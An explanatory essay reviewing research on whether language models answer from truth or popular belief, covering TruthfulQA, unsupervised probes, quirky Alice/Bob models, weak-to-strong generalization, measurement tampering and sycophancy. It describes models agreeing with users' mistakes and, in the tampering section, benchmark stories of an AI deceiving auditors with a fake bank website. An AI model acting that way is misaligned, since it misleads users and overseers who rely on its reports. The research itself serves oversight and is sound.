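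## Do large language models answer from what is true or from what people say?

A network that computes both a true answer and a popular one still has to output one of them. Researchers have tested which one large language models output, and whether the true answer is recoverable from a model that gives a false one. These experiments mainly test for collapse in the answer.

### Popular errors and larger models

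For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They were looking for *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because such answers are likely in its training text. They tested GPT-3 and three other model families on the questions and judged the answers by hand.

The best model was the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. For example, when Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

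The scoring helped small models somewhat, because it counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful. But larger models also did worse than smaller ones on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

The larger models probably did worse because they had learned the popular answers better. Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which could have made the test unfair to GPT-3. But the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, and nobody had used them to select questions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference.

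This is truth-assertion collapse, but the test can't show whether the collapse is in the model's representation or only in its answers. The result also isn't evidence of simplicity bias, because the training objective rewards a model for predicting popular errors wherever they are common in the text. Changing the prompt changed how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts that raised truthfulness may mostly have made it more evasive.

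The trend applies to models trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including some trained on human feedback or able to search the web. These did better, though still much worse than the person. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a current model could score well by repeating memorized corrections. Such a score would be weak evidence of how the model handles misconceptions that nobody has corrected in its training data.

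### Searching for truth without labels

If a model represents the truth but doesn't output it, a *probe* might find it. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Training one normally requires correct labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes a way to do without them, called *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activity on both. After removing the average difference between the two endings, it trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. Call these p₁ and p₂. For each question, the probe's loss is

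[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]².

The first term is large if the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second is large if neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. The probes stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to answer wrongly, which suggests that the models contained information about the truth that wasn't reflected in their answers.

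In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss can't identify truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing more than ten words. If it outputs p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. A probe that reports the popular answer also has zero loss. What the probe finds therefore depends on which feature is easiest to find in the model's activity, as in the experiments on shortcuts.

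Researchers tested probes that were supposed to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead of the review's sentiment.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted her opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. In a third test, Alice gave the right topic for every text except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The researchers trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting points, and almost half predicted her wrong answers about companies. Two other unsupervised methods usually gave the right topic.

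Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model still represented the correct answers. It also represented something related to Alice's opinion, and the search often found that instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film experiment may have tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion as such.

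They expect better consistency tests to have the same problem. Predicting internet text is easier for a model that represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs may be consistent. A consensus variable could pass such tests for the same reason.

More recent methods look for a whole set of labels that fit together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model labels a collection of questions. The method splits the questions into parts and relabels each part using the model trained on the others. It then removes logical contradictions and repeats the process, which should make the labels better at predicting one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched training on correct labels. It argues that coherent labels are those with a short description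 for someone who already has the pretrained model. If so, the methods should work well where the true labels have the shortest description, but a misconception that follows a simple rule could survive them.

### Do probes trained on true statements find truth?

Ravfogel and colleagues showed one way in which a direction that separates true from false statements can form, but such a direction may not represent truth in general. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements separated true from false ones almost perfectly from the model's fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the probes misclassified nearly all negated statements, labelling true ones as false and false ones as true.

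A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake, accepting both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". But probes trained on plain statements classified negated ones well in the middle layers, so the model has apparently combined the association with the word "not" by that point.

Results conflict on whether probes generalise across other kinds of variation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a truth direction, but reports that its probes generalised well. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds that the directions for correct answers on different tasks are nearly at right angles, so a probe for one task is almost useless on another. Even a probe that works on many subjects could be tracking consensus rather than truth if it hasn't been tested on false claims that many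 people believe.

### Alice answers truthfully and Bob doesn't

To test whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that gives false answers, researchers need a model that has the true answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The resulting models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 45 + 31 = 86.

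The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe can fit the training labels either by reading the correct answer, like a direct translator, or by predicting the model's output. The second rule is close to a human simulator, with Bob in place of the human. Since both rules fit the labels equally well, this is a fairly clean test of which one is easier to learn.

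Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of probe scored 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87 on similar questions. The best probes therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. When the questions were no harder than those in training, they recovered 89%.

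So the probes mostly learned to read the correct answer, although predicting the output would also have fitted their training examples. This counts against the idea that imitation is always simpler for a reporter to learn. Probes on the middle layers kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to his answers, perhaps because those layers mostly prepare the output. The easiest rule to learn can therefore differ between layers of the same network.

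One probing method, contrast-consistent search, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. That removes much of its advantage as a method that needs no labels. For Mistral 7B, the average recovery across methods fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers mixed many question formats. It rose to 61% when every question ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. Probes recovered more from more capable models.

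These models must have had the true answer in some form, because training had taught them to give it for Alice. A model that has learned a popular error from text may not contain the true answer, in which case a probe could not find it. Bob's errors also followed rules the researchers invented, and a single name triggered them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on this work by training an additional persona within the model to report the model's knowledge, which gives the persona direct access to the model's internal state. Here too, training could teach the persona to report either the truth or something that matches the truth during training.

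### Does a strong model copy a weak teacher's mistakes?

The probes were trained on correct labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when some labels are wrong. They trained a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model represents a human teacher, and the larger one represents an AI system that knows more than the teacher.

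To measure how far the larger model improves on its teacher, they compare it with the same model trained on correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the student trained on correct labels 90%, the share is 50%. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have a share of zero. With unlimited data, perfect copying would minimise the training loss, so any share above zero means that the student has not fully learned what it was trained to do.

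The students came from the GPT-4 family and differed enormously in size. They almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Higher share |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Lower share |
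| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little help |

The students must have copied some of their teacher's mistakes, because in many cases they agreed with the teacher more often than it was right. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. We would expect the opposite if imitation were simply the easier solution for a capable model.

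When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks. The two-part code may explain this. A pretrained model already has features for the task, so using them takes few additional bits. Describing the teacher's particular mistakes takes more bits, and shortens the total code only after many examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training the student for too long.

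Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

Training on a weak teacher's faulty labels can make the truth easier to find in the student model's internal activity, even when the student copies the teacher's errors in its answers. On some of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate after the model had learned from its weak teacher. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

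The main reason for caution is that these students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas every model trained on human text has learned to imitate people. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make human errors easier to copy. In their initial experiments with other kinds of faulty labels, students outperformed their teachers by more when the errors were harder to imitate. Popular misconceptions are probably among the easiest errors for a language model to imitate.

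### When every measurement looks right

A teacher can also be wrong because someone has tampered with the evidence, as in the vault with the fake picture. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns that thought experiment into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, lets a protector and a robber take turns to act, and ends with three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and replace the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements then look right although the diamond is gone.

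The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. They then tried to turn it into a detector for the diamond. They had 5,000 simple programs without tampering, where the measurements could be trusted, and 20,000 others where they could not. On the simple programs, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements look right" are always both true or both false, so a detector trained only on these programs could learn to report either one.

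One technique trains a probe on programs in which the measurements disagree. Something like tampering must have happened in those programs, so the probe can learn to recognise its traces and then be used to check programs where all the measurements look right. This technique and three others beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on correct answers.

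The techniques did less well on stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors, for example with a fake bank website. A detector trained on correct answers was nearly perfect, but the best technique that didn't use them was far behind, and some probes trained on the trusted stories rated faked successes above real ones. On a third dataset, which asked whether a program that passes its tests is really correct, no technique closed much of the gap. The model was poor at that task even with correct answers, so imitation may not explain the failure.

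Roger and colleagues call the diamond programs the least realistic of their datasets, so the better results on them may not carry over to real tampering. The results on the stories are more worrying for anyone hoping to train a direct translator. Training on easy cases sometimes produced a rule that tended to get the hard cases wrong, even though the text contained the information needed to judge them correctly.

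### When the fact replaces the belief

A model can also make the opposite error, answering from what it estimates to be true when asked what someone believes. Suppose someone writes, "I believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon," and asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, although the belief is false, but a model making this error would answer no.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that language models were 86% accurate in scenarios built on true statements, but much less accurate when the statements were false, especially in tasks about belief. The models also did not reliably apply the rule that a person can only know something if it is true, and they sometimes relied on the wording instead of reasoning about the claim.

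A model that only reported what people say should easily confirm that a user holds a belief they have just stated. These errors therefore count against the simplest version of collapse. They don't show that the models had a truth variable, because a model might also deny that the user holds the belief if it conflicts with what most people say. The tests are from October 2024, and newer models may do better. Such errors would also matter for a system such as Scientist AI, which must treat it as true that a guide stated something even when the statement itself is false.

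### What training on human approval adds

After *pretraining* a chatbot to predict text, developers usually apply *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it on examples of good answers. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with a high reward.

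The last stage could cause *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this kind of training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with a high reward. A simple case has only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. In the standard form of RLHF, the best policy satisfies

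new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β),

where r₁ is the reward for agreeing, r₂ is the reward for correcting, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the model initially agrees 30% of the time, r₁ − r₂ is 1 and β is 0.5. The odds rise from about 0.43 to 3.2, so the model now agrees 76% of the time. This calculation doesn't involve the complexity of either answer. A model with a perfect truth variable would become sycophantic in the same way, so sycophancy that comes from the reward is no evidence for simplicity bias.

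*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares three open model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase in sycophancy, while preference training added little or nothing, which suggests that the reward is often not the main cause. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only if the rewards favour sycophantic answers. Human approval may still contribute, since people may have chosen the example answers for fine-tuning partly because they liked them.

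Models show some sycophancy even before fine-tuning. In the same comparison, all the pretrained models often gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user. They had the lowest scores on a different test of agreement with the user's opinions, although some of their responses were malformed and so hard to judge.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings about when models start to defer to users. Within the first few billion words or word fragments of pretraining, the model OLMo 2 began to favour an answer suggested in the prompt. Pretrained models seldom gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it without suggesting another, but they began to do so after later training. Text prediction can explain why a model favours a suggested answer, since a document that states an opinion is likely to continue in agreement with it, but not why a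 model gives up a correct answer when no other is suggested.

Counting how often a model changes its answer can also mislead, because the count depends on how confident the model was at the start. Suppose a user's false claim divides the odds of the correct answer by four. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 60% will drop to about 27% and switch. A model that started at 95% will drop to about 83% and keep its answer, although its odds fell by the same factor. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares 13 pretrained and further-trained models and argues that later training mostly changes how firmly a model holds its answer, much more than how far a user's claim shifts the odds. Earlier studies may disagree partly because they didn't separate these two effects.

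### Which results support the prediction?

The prediction is that when the truth and what people say fit the training data equally well, a model will answer with what people say because that is simpler. The experiments differ in how directly they test this:

| Result | Bearing on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised probes often follow Alice's opinion (Farquhar and colleagues) | Fits, though the probes may only have matched words |
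| Some probes trained on trusted stories prefer faked successes (Roger and colleagues) | Fits, but the fault may lie in how the stories differ |
| Probes in middle layers keep tracking the truth for Bob (Mallen and colleagues) | Counts against it |
| Larger students copy fewer of their teacher's errors (Burns and colleagues) | Counts against it, though human errors may be easier to copy |
| Models fail to confirm false beliefs (Suzgun and colleagues) | Counts against the simplest version |
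| Larger models of 2021 repeat more misconceptions (Lin and colleagues) | Fits either view, because the training text rewards the errors |
| Models agree with users' mistakes | Fits either view, because text and rewards can both cause it |

The results against the prediction mostly come from models that already had good features for the task, and from errors that people don't commonly make. Wen and colleagues ran the closest test with real misconceptions. Their model kept switching between truth and plausibility, so neither rule was reliably easier.
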